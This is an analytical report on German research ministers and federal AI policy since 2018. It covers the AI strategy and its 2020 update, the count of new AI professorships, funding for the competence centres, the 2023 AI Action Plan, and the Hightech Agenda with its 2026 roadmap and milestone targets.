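# German research ministers and national AI policy since 2018

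## The research ministry and the AI strategy of 2018 and 2020

Germany's federal research ministry is a main funder of AI research in the country and one of three ministries that lead the national AI strategy. Until May 2025 it was the Federal Ministry of Education and Research (BMBF). It is now the Federal Ministry of Research, Technology and Space (BMFTR). Four ministers have headed it since 2018:

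- Anja Karliczek (CDU, the Christian Democrats), 2018–21
- Bettina Stark-Watzinger (FDP, the liberals), 2021–24
- Cem Özdemir (Greens), 2024–25
- Dorothee Bär (CSU, the CDU's Bavarian sister party), since May 2025

The ministry works mainly through funding. It issues calls for research projects, supports research centres and, with the sixteen states (Länder), helps pay for university posts. Universities and the states that maintain them, not the ministry, appoint professors and decide what each chair is for, as the federal government (Bundesregierung) told parliament in November 2020 in its *Zwischenbilanz bei der Berufung von 100 zusätzlichen KI-Professuren*. The ministry also has little control over AI regulation. In the government's progress report of November 2019, *Zwischenbericht ein Jahr KI-Strategie*, the justice and interior ministries handle that work. The main AI law in Germany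 today is the European Union's AI Act.

### From key points to cabinet decision

The strategy goes back to the coalition agreement between the CDU, the CSU and the Social Democrats (SPD), who wanted Germany to become one of the world's leading places for AI research. Chancellor Angela Merkel invited experts to a hearing on 29 May 2018, and on 18 July the cabinet adopted a paper of key points. The Bundesregierung (2018) announced in it a full strategy by the end of November, in time for a digital summit in Nuremberg. The ministries received no new money at this stage and had to find what they needed within their existing budget plans. The government said it would support new university chairs at selected places, as far as the constitution allowed.

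Expert forums followed, including one on research in Berlin on 13 September, along with an online consultation of nationwide associations and institutions. According to the German Federal Government's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2018), the great majority of the feedback on research favoured a broad, decentralised approach over a single national centre. Some respondents also asked for more research on how to assess algorithms and make them understandable.

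The states had no part in agreeing the text, as the Bundesregierung (2019) confirmed in reply to a parliamentary question (a written inquiry by a party group, which the government must answer in writing). It said that talks with them would come soon. The plan depended on the states for its new university chairs, so it was odd to leave these talks until after the text was agreed.

The cabinet adopted the strategy on 15 November 2018. The research, economics and labour ministries had written it jointly, and it has twelve fields of action:

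- research: strengthening research in Germany and Europe; innovation competitions and European clusters
- business: transfer of results to companies, above all small and medium-sized ones; support for start-ups
- work and skills: change in the labour market; training and the recruitment of specialists
- state, data and rules: AI in public administration; access to data; the regulatory framework; technical standards
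- exchange: national and international networks; dialogue with society

The government intended to provide around €3 billion by the end of 2025. It had put a first €500 million into the 2019 budget "for 2019 and the following years", and it expected business, science and the states to add enough to at least double the total. The research ministry was mainly responsible for two of the promises. Germany was to get at least 100 additional AI professorships, and the existing research centres were to grow into a network of at least twelve "centres and application hubs", with the hubs helping to bring research results into companies. The strategy set no separate deadline for either promise.

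Karliczek (2019) argued for the professorships in *Rede der Bundesministerin für Bildung und Forschung, Anja Karliczek*, a speech to the Bundestag, the federal parliament, on 15 February. She described four pillars: help for companies, talent, networks, and a German path distinct from those of China and the United States. She said that Germany was competing first of all for talent, so the state had to create conditions that would attract the world's best researchers and train the next generation at home.

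Figures from 2019 support what she said about the shortage. That year, 30 percent of the companies in Germany that used AI had AI jobs to fill, and 43 percent of those jobs stayed empty. The figures also show how hard her task was, because universities had to compete for the same people with companies that could often pay better.

### Too little money, and no Franco-German centre

A day before the cabinet met, Bitkom (2018), the German digital industry association, objected that three billion euros came to €500 million a year, which fell far short of the importance the government itself attached to AI. Its president, Achim Berg, praised the 100 professorships as a strong signal but warned that research money would have little effect if regulation then kept companies from using the results.

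When the Greens put the criticism of the €500 million to the government, it replied that the €3 billion covered only the federal budget and that comparisons between countries had to include what the states spent. It added that the figure also left out company spending, and that most federal AI money in the United States was in the defence budget. These points are reasonable, but the government gave no estimate of what the states or companies were spending. It could also have mentioned that, according to an earlier official answer, federal support for AI over the previous thirty years had totalled a little over €500 million.

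Bitkom's figure was too high for the first year. The 2019 budget contained €50 million in new money to spend, plus permission to commit another €450 million for later payment. Both were frozen until the ministries agreed on an overall plan for them. The three lead ministries also had about €92 million for AI measures in their own 2019 budgets, two thirds of it in the research ministry.

The Greens also criticised the lack of clear priorities, target dates and indicators for checking progress. The government had already told the FDP, then in opposition, that AI was developing too fast for detailed output criteria to be of much use for the time being. Its refusal to set such criteria mattered later, because nobody had defined what would count as an additional AI professorship.

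The FDP's own questions concerned France. The governing parties had promised in their coalition agreement to build a publicly run AI centre with French partners. The key points of July 2018 mentioned only a research and innovation network "on the basis of existing structures", and on 1 October the newspaper *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* reported that a physical centre would not be built. According to the newspaper, finding a site had proved too difficult even in Germany, where the states' interests conflicted with those of researchers, who wanted a place that sought-after experts would be willing to move to.

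The government denied that a search for a site had failed. In *Zukunft des geplanten deutsch-französischen Zentrums für Künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesregierung, 2018), it told the FDP that it had never searched for one. It said that it and the French side had together chosen a network, or "virtual centre", and that this was in no way a substitute for a single central institute, which "was and is not" its intention.

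That last sentence is hard to reconcile with the coalition agreement. The practical argument for a network is better than the denial. Existing universities could start quickly, no work had to move to a new institution, and teaching would benefit in several regions instead of one. The original idea survived only as a plan for yearly joint calls for basic research, shared conferences, staff exchanges and joint doctorates.

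### Counting to 100

At the end of 2018 the government could not say how many AI professors Germany had. It told the FDP that AI is a branch of computer science and that the statistics do not usually record branches. In the progress report a year later, it cited a study of AI in university teaching that found 192 professorships with a focus on AI as of February 2019 and 22 more planned. A hundred additional professorships would have increased the existing number by about half.

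According to the same report, 30 new professorships were "advertised worldwide". These were Alexander von Humboldt Professorships for AI, which bring leading researchers to Germany from abroad, and the plan was to fill up to 30 of them by 2024. The industry was impatient. Bitkom's *KI-Forschung in Deutschland* (2020) was subtitled "the hard road to 100 new AI professorships", and the association argued that Germany needed more than extra professorships to compete at the top level.

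In September 2020 Karliczek told the Bundestag's study commission on AI that universities had filled 28 posts. A dispute about the count began at once. According to a press report that the opposition party AfD cited in a parliamentary question, 15 of the 28 came from the tenure-track programme, which the federation and the states had set up in 2016 for 1,000 posts across all subjects. A tenure-track post is a junior professorship that becomes permanent after a successful review. The AfD complained that other posts had only a loose connection with AI, and named a chair for civil law and technology law at Humboldt University in Berlin.

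The government confirmed the figure of 15. It argued that leaving out the successful older programmes would distort the picture, because it had been supporting AI for many years and the strategy was a framework for both existing and new programmes. Its count included posts that resulted from ministry funding and posts that the states had created in connection with the same programmes.

That answer fairly describes what the ministry was paying for, but it is less convincing as a justification for the word "additional". A 2016 programme of 1,000 posts, open to every subject, would presumably have produced some AI professors without an AI strategy.

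At the beginning of May 2022 the ministry, by then under Stark-Watzinger, announced that the hundredth additional professorship was filled. The OECD, in its *Artificial Intelligence Review of Germany*, accepts that date, treats 2025 as the deadline, and puts the total at 150 by 2023. It also gives the breakdown by programme:

| Source of funding | AI professorships by 2023 |
|---|---|
| Tenure-track programme | 85 |
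| AI competence centres at universities | 24 |
| Alexander von Humboldt Professorships for AI | 18 |
| Joint appointments of research institutes and universities | 15 |
| German Research Foundation (DFG) | 8 |
| Total | 150 |

By its own count, the ministry reached its target three years early. Without the tenure-track posts, the figure for 2023 is 65, still some way short of the target. The published numbers do not show how many of the 85 would have gone to AI anyway.

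Researchers had a different complaint, about who the new professors were. Schmitz-Kuhl (2022) spoke to the heads of several AI centres for *Ready, Set, Research!* two months after the announcement and found that only 15 of the 100 posts were at the university centres, mostly in Munich and Tübingen. Katharina Morik, spokesperson of the centre in Dortmund and Bonn, said that Germany needed people who develop new methods, not "hyphenated" AI professors from other disciplines who merely use AI. Schmitz-Kuhl called it unclear whether the other 85 were of that kind, and the official count does not distinguish the two groups.

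### Permanent money for the AI competence centres

The university centres predate the strategy by a few months. The one in Tübingen, for example, grew out of a machine-learning programme that the ministry started in 2018, according to Cyber Valley's *Almost 20 million for Tübingen AI Center*. In her February 2019 speech, Karliczek counted four centres, in Berlin, Munich, Dortmund and Tübingen. Dresden/Leipzig, where the ministry had previously funded big-data research, was the fifth. The sixth AI competence centre is the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), a much older institute that concentrates on applied work and is owned jointly by the public sector and companies.

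An advisory board with international members assessed the centres' expansion plans favourably in June 2019, and the government decided to double their project funding by 2022. The centres were supposed to supply many of the new professorships, but most could not start recruiting. Project funding runs for a few years, while a professor's post may last for decades, and universities hesitate to advertise posts when they cannot count on the money afterwards. Only Bavaria and Baden-Württemberg went ahead, because they had the means and the political will to use their own money.

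The remedy came from the Joint Science Conference (GWK), the body in which the federal and state governments decide on shared research funding. Its members voted unanimously on 13 November 2020, with Karliczek in the chair, to put the five university centres on permanent funding if each passed a scientific review. GWK's *Bund und Länder stärken die Förderung von Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2020) sets out the terms:

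- The federation and the state in which a centre lies each pay half.
- The federal share is at most €50 million a year for all five, with a ceiling of between €7.5 million and €12.5 million for each centre.
- The five states are Baden-Württemberg, Bavaria, Berlin, North Rhine-Westphalia and Saxony.

On the same day, the GWK agreed on a second programme, worth about €133 million over four years, for AI courses and AI-supported teaching at universities. The federal government pays 90 percent of this programme's cost.

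Permanent funding started on 1 July 2022, six months later than planned. The search for professors could then begin in earnest outside the two southern states. Plans for Tübingen included eight new full professorships, according to idw, a German science news service. The university centres had 15 of the new posts in mid-2022 and 24 in the OECD's later count. After a review in 2022, the ministry separately agreed to pay DFKI up to €11 million a year for seven years, and DFKI's host states agreed to match that, according to DFKI's *Successful evaluation* (2022).

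Some of the centres' leaders thought the funding was small. Klaus-Robert Müller, co-director of the Berlin centre, told Schmitz-Kuhl that colleagues in Montreal received at least ten times as much. Morik wanted to know where the money was going, given that the AI strategy by then stood at €5 billion. Schmitz-Kuhl compared the €50 million with that €5 billion, but the first figure covers one year and the second covers seven. The share is still small on a fairer comparison, since the permanent federal funding for the five centres from July 2022 to the end of 2025 comes to at most €175 million, less than 4 percent of the total. Morik was also annoyed that Karliczek had asked her to coordinate the network without providing adequate funds for it. Müller was less troubled and thought some competition among the centres was good for research.

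The government promised "at least twelve centres and application hubs". In 2020 it explained that the six existing centres would form the core and that hubs, still to be set up, would make up the rest. The current *AI Monitoring* from Plattform Lernende Systeme, the government's own expert platform on AI, still shows six centres.

### The 2020 update and the €5 billion

The government had meant to revise the strategy at the beginning of 2020, but then the pandemic began. In June 2020 the coalition's stimulus package added €2 billion to the €3 billion already planned for AI up to 2025. The cabinet adopted the 2020 update of the strategy on 2 December.

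Besides the pandemic, the Bundesregierung (2020) gave reasons that reflect mixed results from the first two years. Germany ranked fifth in the world by number of AI publications, but AI research was growing fast everywhere, and the country would have to expand its own to keep up. Only about 6 percent of companies surveyed for the economics ministry used AI. More AI specialists with doctorates were leaving Germany than arriving. Experts at seven forums had urged the government to concentrate its efforts and connect the many initiatives.

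The 2020 update replaced the twelve fields with five priorities: people, research, transfer and application, the regulatory framework, and society. Three themes run through all five: pandemic control, the environment and climate, and European and international cooperation. The update kept the target of 100 professorships but made larger changes to research equipment and the centres. Part of the additional €2 billion was for supercomputers, and the government wanted to speed up the expansion of the national supercomputing centres to exascale, or a billion billion calculations a second. It also confirmed permanent funding for the five university centres and aimed to link them with regional companies.

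Members of the Bundestag had complained in a 2020 parliamentary question that the 2019 progress report rested on no measurable criteria. In a small concession to these critics, the government was now assembling indicators on the use of AI in companies, AI in university teaching, publications and public opinion. The indicators track the state of AI in Germany but do not show which changes the strategy caused.

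The ministries were slow to spend the money. In September 2021 Anna Christmann, a Green member of the Bundestag, asked how much of the €5 billion had been spent. According to the government's answer, reported by Schmitz-Kuhl, the ministries had almost €3.5 billion in their budgets and had spent €346.5 million of it, less than a tenth, nearly three years after the strategy began. The delay was probably due partly to the wait for agreement between ministries. The first tranche was frozen in 2019 because there was no overall plan, and the cabinet adopted the 2020 update, again without a plan for dividing the new €2 billion.

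By March 2024 the position was better. Replying to a parliamentary question from the CDU/CSU, the Bundesregierung (2024) gave these figures for the years since 2018:

| | € billion |
|---|---|
| Announced up to 2025 | 5.0 |
| Additional money made available | 3.5 |
| Of this, spent | 1.97 |
| Of this, committed but not yet spent | 1.04 |

The €3.5 billion consisted of €500 million from each of the 2019, 2020 and 2021 budgets and €2 billion from the stimulus package. Most of the spending therefore came after Karliczek had left office, from money her government had set aside. This is to be expected with projects that run for several years, but with less than two years to go, the ministries had spent only 39 percent of the announced sum.

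The government did not explain what had become of the other €1.5 billion. It may have come from general growth in research spending. In 2019 the government told the Greens that the original €3 billion would include part of that growth, which would not appear in a count of additional AI funds. If so, the government never promised €5 billion in new money, although the public could easily have thought it had.

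The AI Monitoring lists €3.01 billion in additional funding, which matches the sum of the spent and committed funds in the answer of March 2024. The figure dates from January 2024, and the platform has not updated it.

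## The AI Action Plan of 2023 and the end of the coalition

Bettina Stark-Watzinger became research minister in December 2021, in a coalition of the SPD, the Greens and her own party, the FDP. On 30 November 2022, the American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT to the public, and a million people signed up within five days. Stark-Watzinger decided that the government's usual strategy process was too slow for AI policy. The resulting AI Action Plan of 2023 set out what her ministry, then called the BMBF, would do within its own remit.

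The ministry acknowledged that German AI research was among the best in the world but had seldom led to products that people noticed. Only two of the 36 most important machine-learning systems released in 2022 came from Germany. Private investors put $2.35 billion into German AI that year, about half as much as in Britain and a twentieth as much as in the United States. Only 15 percent of German companies used AI.

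### A plan for one ministry

Stark-Watzinger could not revise the AI strategy alone, because it belongs to the whole government and her ministry shares the lead with the economics and labour ministries. Talks on the strategy had already begun, and the federal government later listed a meeting of department heads on 20 April 2023 and five workshops that July. She went ahead with her action plan without waiting for a result. In the foreword she wrote that the plan was not a new AI strategy but a way of carrying out the existing one in her own field. She hoped that other ministries would contribute and that they would then all revise the strategy together.

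The minister saved time by acting without the other ministries' agreement, but this left gaps, above all in her main aim of turning research into business. For instance, the ministry acknowledged that German AI start-ups had trouble finding venture capital but left that problem to other parts of the government.

Stark-Watzinger presented the plan on 23 August 2023 but published only a short summary, and the full text followed on 7 November. When the CDU/CSU, by then in opposition, asked why, the government replied in *Veröffentlichung, Umsetzung und Einordnung des Künstliche Intelligenz Aktionsplans* (2023) that the ministry had wanted to discuss its ideas with others at an early stage. That would be a good reason to circulate a draft, but the ministry had already announced more than €1.6 billion over the parliamentary term, and for ten weeks outsiders had little information about what the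 money was for.

### Eleven fields of action

The ministry counted 50 measures that were already running and promised at least 20 more. It arranged them in eleven fields:

- infrastructure: the research base; new research approaches; computing power and data; skills
- application and transfer: business; health; society and science; education
- conditions for success: European and international cooperation; public debate and research across disciplines; regulation

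The largest regular research item was the €61 million a year that the ministry promised for the AI competence centres, exactly the sum of the ceilings it had already agreed for the five university centres and DFKI. A new funding line for flexible, resilient and efficient machine-learning models had opened in September. The large public research centres were also to build foundation models (large models that others can adapt to many purposes) for work on the earth, the environment, energy and climate.

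The ministry wanted Germany to specialise in "hybrid" AI, which combines machine learning with other AI methods. The ministry argued that large models had systematic limits, including a poor grasp of mathematics and logic, and even that generative systems did not use "genuine" AI methods. This judgement now looks wrong, as large models have since become very good at mathematics and produced most of the field's progress. The ministry's interest in small models that need less data and energy was easier to justify, because Germany had much less computing power than the United States.

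Computing power was the most expensive kind of infrastructure in the plan. JUPITER, a supercomputer at the Jülich research centre in North Rhine-Westphalia, was to start work in the last quarter of 2024 as Europe's first exascale machine, but it did not officially open until September 2025. New systems in Munich and Stuttgart were due in 2026 and 2027.

Companies had difficulty getting time on these machines, which exist mainly for research. The ministry wanted to open them to start-ups and provide more access through four AI service centres. Mario Brandenburg, Stark-Watzinger's parliamentary state secretary (a junior minister), explained the idea to the Bundestag's research committee on 29 November, saying that Germany had capacity but might not be distributing it well (Deutscher Bundestag, *Wortprotokoll der 61. Sitzung*, 2023). As far as EU state aid rules allowed, start-ups could test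 early models on public machines before they had a commercial product, and would not have to turn to American cloud companies.

The main new measure for skills was a programme for research groups led by early-career women. The ministry was already funding 42 groups of young AI researchers. For business, it offered small and medium-sized companies advice and grants, planned regional AI clusters around strong research sites, and announced a separate plan for robotics. The health measures included better data sharing in research on cancer and long COVID, and AI systems to help hospital staff and carers.

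Education was harder for the ministry to influence because the states run the schools. It could fund research, encourage the states to write joint guidelines on AI, and connect the AI competence centres with the centres that train teachers in digital methods. Brandenburg told the committee that €92 million of the Digital Pact for schools, a joint programme with the states, was for AI. In her foreword, Stark-Watzinger had named education as one of four areas where Germany should reach the top, along with robotics, health and start-ups. Yet when the CDU/CSU asked about money for research on AI in education, the government said it planned no new grants in 2024.

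### Goals without dates

In 2018 the government had refused to set detailed criteria for the AI strategy. The ministry was now more willing to commit itself, and several of its goals can be measured:

- more AI publications than Britain, and so first place in Europe
- twice as many AI patents, level with Japan and South Korea
- a place for AI researchers among the ten largest groups of supercomputer users
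- at least 50 percent women in a funding path for young AI researchers that runs from degree to professorship

The ministry set no deadlines for these goals, so there was no point at which they could be judged missed. Other goals were vaguer. The share of companies using AI was to rise "substantially", and the number of AI start-ups from universities and research institutes was to rise by an unspecified amount.

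The publication goal also fits poorly with the ministry's own account of the problem. Germany was already among the top five or six countries for AI publications, and its weakness was in turning research into products. A doubling of patents would be a better measure of progress on that, although a patent does not guarantee a product either.

### The ministry's AI budget

The ministry published one table of its AI spending:

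| Year | AI budget (€ million) | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 17.4 | spent |
| 2018 | 20.5 | spent |
| 2019 | 41.9 | spent |
| 2020 | 85.7 | spent |
| 2021 | 120.2 | spent |
| 2022 | 280.4 | spent |
| 2023 | 427.2 | planned |
| 2024 | 483.3 | planned |

The amounts for 2022 to 2024 total €1,190.9 million. To reach the promised €1.6 billion by the end of the term in autumn 2025, the ministry would have needed at least another €409 million in 2025. That was less than it planned for 2024, so the promise was plausible, but there was no budget for 2025 yet.

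The CDU/CSU asked about the gap. The federal government explained that the €1.6 billion consisted of money spent or committed since the start of the term, plus the spending and the commitments for later years that the draft 2024 budget would allow. The total could therefore include money that the ministry would pay out only after the term. It also depended on parliament approving the funds.

Some of the increase of almost €150 million shown in the table for 2023 comes from a new way of counting. Until 2022 the ministry had counted only its share of the additional money for the AI strategy, but for the plan it also counted other projects with a clear connection to AI. The government conceded that the figures for 2022 were only partly comparable with those from 2023 onwards. Nearly half of the money for 2024, €232.8 million, came from the stimulus package that the previous government had agreed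 in 2020.

The figures up to 2022 are final. It is unclear whether the ministry spent what it had planned for 2023 and 2024. The federal government still cited the figure of more than €1.6 billion in August 2024, three months before the coalition broke up.

Other ministries were under more pressure. In its *KIBV Statement KI Aktionsplan BMBF* of August 2023, the KI Bundesverband, an association of about 400 German AI companies, warned of marked cuts to AI spending across the ministries in the draft budget for 2024. Total AI spending seems to have changed little in the end. According to an answer from the Bundesregierung in February 2024, all ministries combined had spent €1.54 billion on AI in 2022 and 2023 and had already committed €836 million for 2024. AI made up about 0.19 percent of the federal budget in 2023 and 0.18 percent in 2024.

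### How much of it was new?

The SPD's parliamentary group welcomed the full plan on the day it came out. In *Die deutsche Antwort auf ChatGPT*, Mann (2023) called it "the German answer to ChatGPT", a much grander description than Stark-Watzinger's own. The opposition thought most of it was old.

The 150 AI professorships became the best-known example. The ministry listed them under "new features" in its August summary, and the CDU/CSU took this as a promise of 150 more posts and asked where they would be and who would pay for them. The government replied that all 150 already existed but were now meant to serve as a nucleus for training more AI specialists, for example through new courses. The misunderstanding was hardly the CDU/CSU's fault, since even after this answer Brandenburg told the committee that the earlier target of 100 "was raised to 150", as if the plan had added posts.

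In the committee, Thomas Jarzombek of the CDU called the plan a "simulation" of government work. He quoted a headline from Research.Table, a specialist news service, that described it as a list of old projects. He said the only new thing he had heard that morning was one funding line for generative AI, and suggested that the committee discuss that instead. He contrasted the plan with two private investments that he said the government had nothing to do with. The Schwarz Group, a retail company, was investing €2 billion in AI in Heilbronn, and the AI company Aleph Alpha had attracted €500 million.

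Anna Christmann of the Greens answered that the real hot air had been the €5 billion promised in the previous term, of which the ministries had spent little more than €1 billion. She was right that the money had been spent slowly. By October 2023, spending had still reached only €1.57 billion. But the SPD, now her coalition partner, had shared responsibility for that record. Christmann also argued that a general strategy needed concrete measures like those in the plan. Holger Mann of the SPD cited the ministry's growing AI budget as proof that the coalition took the subject seriously.

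The government's own figures mostly support Jarzombek. The CDU/CSU had asked how much was available for new AI grants in 2024 under each line of the ministry's budget, and for most lines the government said none were planned. The amounts it gave add up to about €15 million, compared with a planned AI budget of €483.3 million. The comparison is a little harsh, because new projects cost little in their first year and the government gave no figure for one programme, on AI in biodiversity research. Two of the promised initiatives, on AI inspired by neurobiology and on digital health, had neither a budget nor a starting date. Most of the money for 2024 was clearly going to existing centres and projects.

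Permanent research centres need steady funding more than new programmes, and Christmann urged the ministry to keep up its support for them. But Stark-Watzinger had justified the plan by the urgent need for new impetus after ChatGPT, and it contained little new money for that purpose.

### What the industry wanted

Bitkom (2023) welcomed the plan on the day of its August launch and agreed that Germany should expand its research. But it found no explanation of how the plan would fit into the government's overall strategy, and it considered the transfer of research to business perhaps the country's greatest weakness. In its survey of 605 companies, 24 percent placed Germany among the world leaders in AI research, while only 2 percent saw it as the leading nation in AI. Bitkom also blamed strict German rules on data use, which a research ministry could do little to change alone.

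The AI companies complained mainly about funding and computing hardware. The KI Bundesverband (2023) had expected the full plan to show how the ministry would divide the €1.6 billion, but found only the table of yearly totals. It suspected, with some grounds, that the ministry was counting projects whose main purpose was not AI. For example, the ministry included the National Research Data Infrastructure in its plan but could not say which part of that programme's work was for AI, because the programme's 27 consortia also deal with many other questions.

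The association was also disappointed by the plans for computing power. It had welcomed the August summary because the ministry promised to expand AI computing and open it to smaller companies. In the full text, it found only plans to expand existing supercomputing centres, and none for large data centres built specifically for AI. It also found no solution to the practical problem of how AI developers apply for computing time.

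In January 2023 the KI Bundesverband published its own proposal for such a data centre, called Large European AI Models (LEAM). In its answer of February 2024, the federal government said that it had examined the proposal and found it unsuitable, without explaining why, and that there was no money for it in any case. It admitted in the same document that companies in Germany, especially smaller ones and start-ups, had too little computing capacity for large AI models. Its main remedy was the AI service centres, but it did not say how much capacity they would add.

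Holders of Humboldt Professorships met in Aachen in September 2023 and called for more investment in AI, so that Germany would not become dependent on foreign technology. One of them told the newspaper *Die Welt* that investment had to rise tenfold. The government replied that their declaration overlapped largely with measures it had already started. The overlap can only have been in the aims, since nobody in the government was planning a tenfold increase.

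### The revision that never came

The KI Bundesverband wanted an updated strategy for the whole government. Officially, Stark-Watzinger did too, and she had described her plan as a first step towards one. In March 2024 the CDU/CSU asked for the timetable and milestones.

The Bundesregierung gave none. When the CDU/CSU asked whether it still intended to revise the strategy, and with what priorities, it referred them to an earlier written answer. It listed the occasions since August 2022 on which ministries had discussed the strategy. Most were general meetings of state secretaries on digital policy or cabinet retreats, and the latest was on 29 February 2024. Only the workshops of July 2023 look like detailed work on the text.

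The CDU/CSU also asked whether the labour, economics and digital ministries would produce their own action plans, as Stark-Watzinger had hoped. The government avoided a direct answer. It said the three lead ministries were working together on carrying out the strategy and on "any readjustments", which was much less ambitious than a revision. It had meanwhile commissioned the OECD to compare German AI with that of other countries and make recommendations. The OECD published its review in June 2024.

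The coalition never adopted a revised strategy, so the 2020 update, written two years before ChatGPT, remained the government's latest common plan for AI. The ministries probably didn't have much reason to push for a new one. Stark-Watzinger already had her own plan, and a new strategy would have raised the question of new money at a bad time, because the Federal Constitutional Court had struck down part of the government's borrowing in November 2023. The research committee planned to discuss the consequences for its own field on 29 November, but postponed the item. The ministries do not seem to have disagreed openly about what a new strategy should contain.

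### Özdemir's six months

The coalition ended on 6 November 2024, when Chancellor Olaf Scholz dismissed his finance minister, Christian Lindner of the FDP. Stark-Watzinger left the government with most of her party's ministers. Cem Özdemir of the Greens took over the research ministry the next day and kept his post as agriculture minister. The government no longer had a majority, had no approved budget for 2025 and could start few new programmes. The Bundestag election followed on 23 February 2025, about seven months early.

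Özdemir presented no AI plan of his own. EuroHPC, the European supercomputing partnership, made the most important AI decisions for German research in those months. It selected Stuttgart in December 2024 and Jülich, with JUPITER, in March 2025 as sites for "AI factories", centres that combine a supercomputer with advice and support for companies and researchers who want to train AI models. The AI factories addressed the KI Bundesverband's complaint that smaller companies could not get enough computing time.

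Özdemir can take only limited credit for them. The German sites had to compete for selection, and the project at Jülich depended on a supercomputer that his predecessors had planned and funded. His ministry mainly had to keep such commitments going until there was a new government.

During the election campaign, in January 2025, the CDU/CSU parliamentary group submitted a parliamentary question examining the coalition's record, *100 Fragen zur bildungs- und forschungspolitischen Bilanz* (2025). The government replied six days before the vote. The CDU/CSU won the election, and on 6 May 2025 Özdemir handed the ministry to Dorothee Bär. The additional AI money planned since 2018 was due to run out at the end of 2025.

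## Dorothee Bär and the Hightech Agenda since 2025

Before she took over the research ministry, Dorothee Bär was the federal government's digital commissioner from 2018 to 2021, while Karliczek and her colleagues were writing and revising the AI strategy. Her AI policy as research minister is part of the Hightech Agenda, a wider innovation programme that the cabinet adopted on 30 July 2025. The agenda's main AI target is for ten percent of German economic output to be based on AI by 2030, which is more ambitious than anything in the earlier plans.

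### A ministry without education

Chancellor Friedrich Merz reorganised the ministries by decree on 6 May 2025, the day he took office. The research ministry lost education to the family ministry and gained space policy. It kept research funding and federal student grants. According to the Bundesregierung's *Bilanz des ersten Regierungsjahres der Bundesministerin für Forschung, Technologie und Raumfahrt* (2026), 171.5 posts went to the enlarged family ministry, while 44.5 came from the economics ministry and nine from the transport ministry. These transfers left the research ministry 118 posts smaller. It now has a department for space and security, and a staff unit for the Hightech Agenda attached to Bär's office.

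The government also created a ministry for digital affairs and state modernisation (BMDS, here the digital ministry), headed by Karsten Wildberger. Broadly, the research ministry funds AI research, new models and scientific supercomputers, while the digital ministry handles AI in public administration, conditions for commercial data centres and the German rules for enforcing the AI Act. In September 2025 the digital ministry presented a draft law that would make the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecoms and energy, the main supervisor under the Act.

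The research and digital ministries' work on AI overlaps a good deal. The government's AI roadmap of May 2026, Hightech Agenda Deutschland's *Technologie-Roadmap Künstliche Intelligenz*, has 25 milestones and lists the ministries involved in each. The research ministry is involved in 15 and the digital ministry in eight. Of the digital ministry's eight, four are on value creation and four on computing and data capacity, and it shares all but the one on AI in public administration with the research ministry. The economics ministry also has a large role, mainly in industrial AI and start-ups.

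The new government did not carry out its original plan to bring innovation and technology policy together, according to the Commission of Experts for Research and Innovation (Expertenkommission Forschung und Innovation, EFI), which reports to the government every year. The commission's *Gutachten zu Forschung, Innovation und technologischer Leistungsfähigkeit Deutschlands 2026* therefore described close cooperation between ministries as all the more urgent, but found no clear commitment to it in the Agenda. A strategy group that has met at the chancellery since November 2025 may help, because it includes the finance, economics, research and digital ministries.

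### Ten percent of the economy

The Bundesregierung (2026) called the Agenda a "radical new start" in research policy. It concentrates on six key technologies: AI, quantum technologies, microelectronics, biotechnology, fusion and climate-neutral energy, and climate-neutral mobility. The Bundesministerium für Forschung, Technologie und Raumfahrt, in *Hightech Agenda Deutschland*, set three goals for AI, each with "flagship" measures:

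- **Value creation:** reach the ten percent target and raise productivity, with a robotics programme from 2026, joint projects between AI developers and major industries, and support for start-ups.
- **Capacity:** make computing power, data, software and AI chips easier to obtain, expand the AI service centres and bring at least one European "AI gigafactory" to Germany.
- **Innovation:** make Germany a central player in the next generation of AI, with funding for new models, stronger research centres and a software engineering programme from 2027.

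The Agenda also promised that Germany would host an international AI summit before the end of the parliamentary term.

Ten percent of German output is more than €400 billion a year. The ministry cites studies estimating that AI could add €300 billion to €400 billion a year in Germany, but that estimate covers only new value. If the target also counts existing production, such as cars from a factory that has started using AI, it may be fairly easy to reach. If it counts only new value, Germany would need to achieve slightly more within five years than the studies consider possible.

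The whole Agenda has a budget of €18 billion up to 2029, part of which comes from the special fund for infrastructure and climate neutrality. EFI puts the amount for AI at about €1.5 billion, or a twelfth of the total. All measures depend on the money being available in the federal budget.

In November 2025, 13 EU countries started a joint project on industrial AI, in a format that makes it easier to fund companies across borders. Germany is providing €1 billion, and its economics ministry coordinates the project.

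### The roadmap of May 2026

The government published the roadmap as version 1.0 and intends to revise it regularly. It kept the three goals and added a fourth, on health. Every milestone has a date, which is a clear improvement on the AI Action Plan of 2023. Seven of them also have a substantial numerical target:

| Milestone | Year |
|---|---|
| At least 100 examples of research transferred into practice | 2028 |
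| At least three European "frontier AI labs" | 2028 |
| More than 70 percent of health and care institutions using AI for documentation | 2028 |
| More than 50 percent of small and medium-sized manufacturers using AI in core processes | 2029 |
| At least three AI systems for specific fields | 2029 |
| 4,000 AI start-ups, four times as many as in 2025 | 2030 |
| Twice the data centre capacity, and four times the capacity for AI and high-performance computing | 2030 |

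None of the eight value creation milestones measures the ten percent target itself. The 100 transfer examples are easy to count, but an example that nobody copies adds little to the economy. Test centres for AI applications are due by 2028, and progress is measured by their number, but no minimum is set. Hesse, Hamburg, Saxony and other states already have such facilities, so the federal government could declare this milestone met without building much.

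The target for manufacturers is far more demanding. According to Eurostat figures that EFI cites, 23.1 percent of German companies with 10 to 49 employees and 35.6 percent of those with 50 to 249 used AI in 2025. These shares cover all industries and any kind of use, including simple chatbots. The share using AI in core processes must be lower, and the government will need a different survey to measure it.

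The baseline for the target of 4,000 AI start-ups is uncertain because it depends on which companies count as start-ups. Starting from 1,000, the number would have to grow four-fold. EFI's data from a commercial database suggest that Germany had only about 620 AI companies less than five years old in February 2025, and from that baseline the number would have to grow more than six-fold.

The other four milestones, all for 2030, are vaguer. The government wants Germany to produce "substantially" more AI products, become a leading market for industrial AI, use more AI in public administration and raise the share of women in AI. It names an indicator for each, such as market share, but sets no target value.

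New supercomputers in Munich and Stuttgart are due to start operating in 2027, and a gigafactory in 2028. These milestones are easy to check, as is the planned growth in computing capacity if the government publishes a baseline. Two other milestones, on shared data and AI skills, have no numerical targets.

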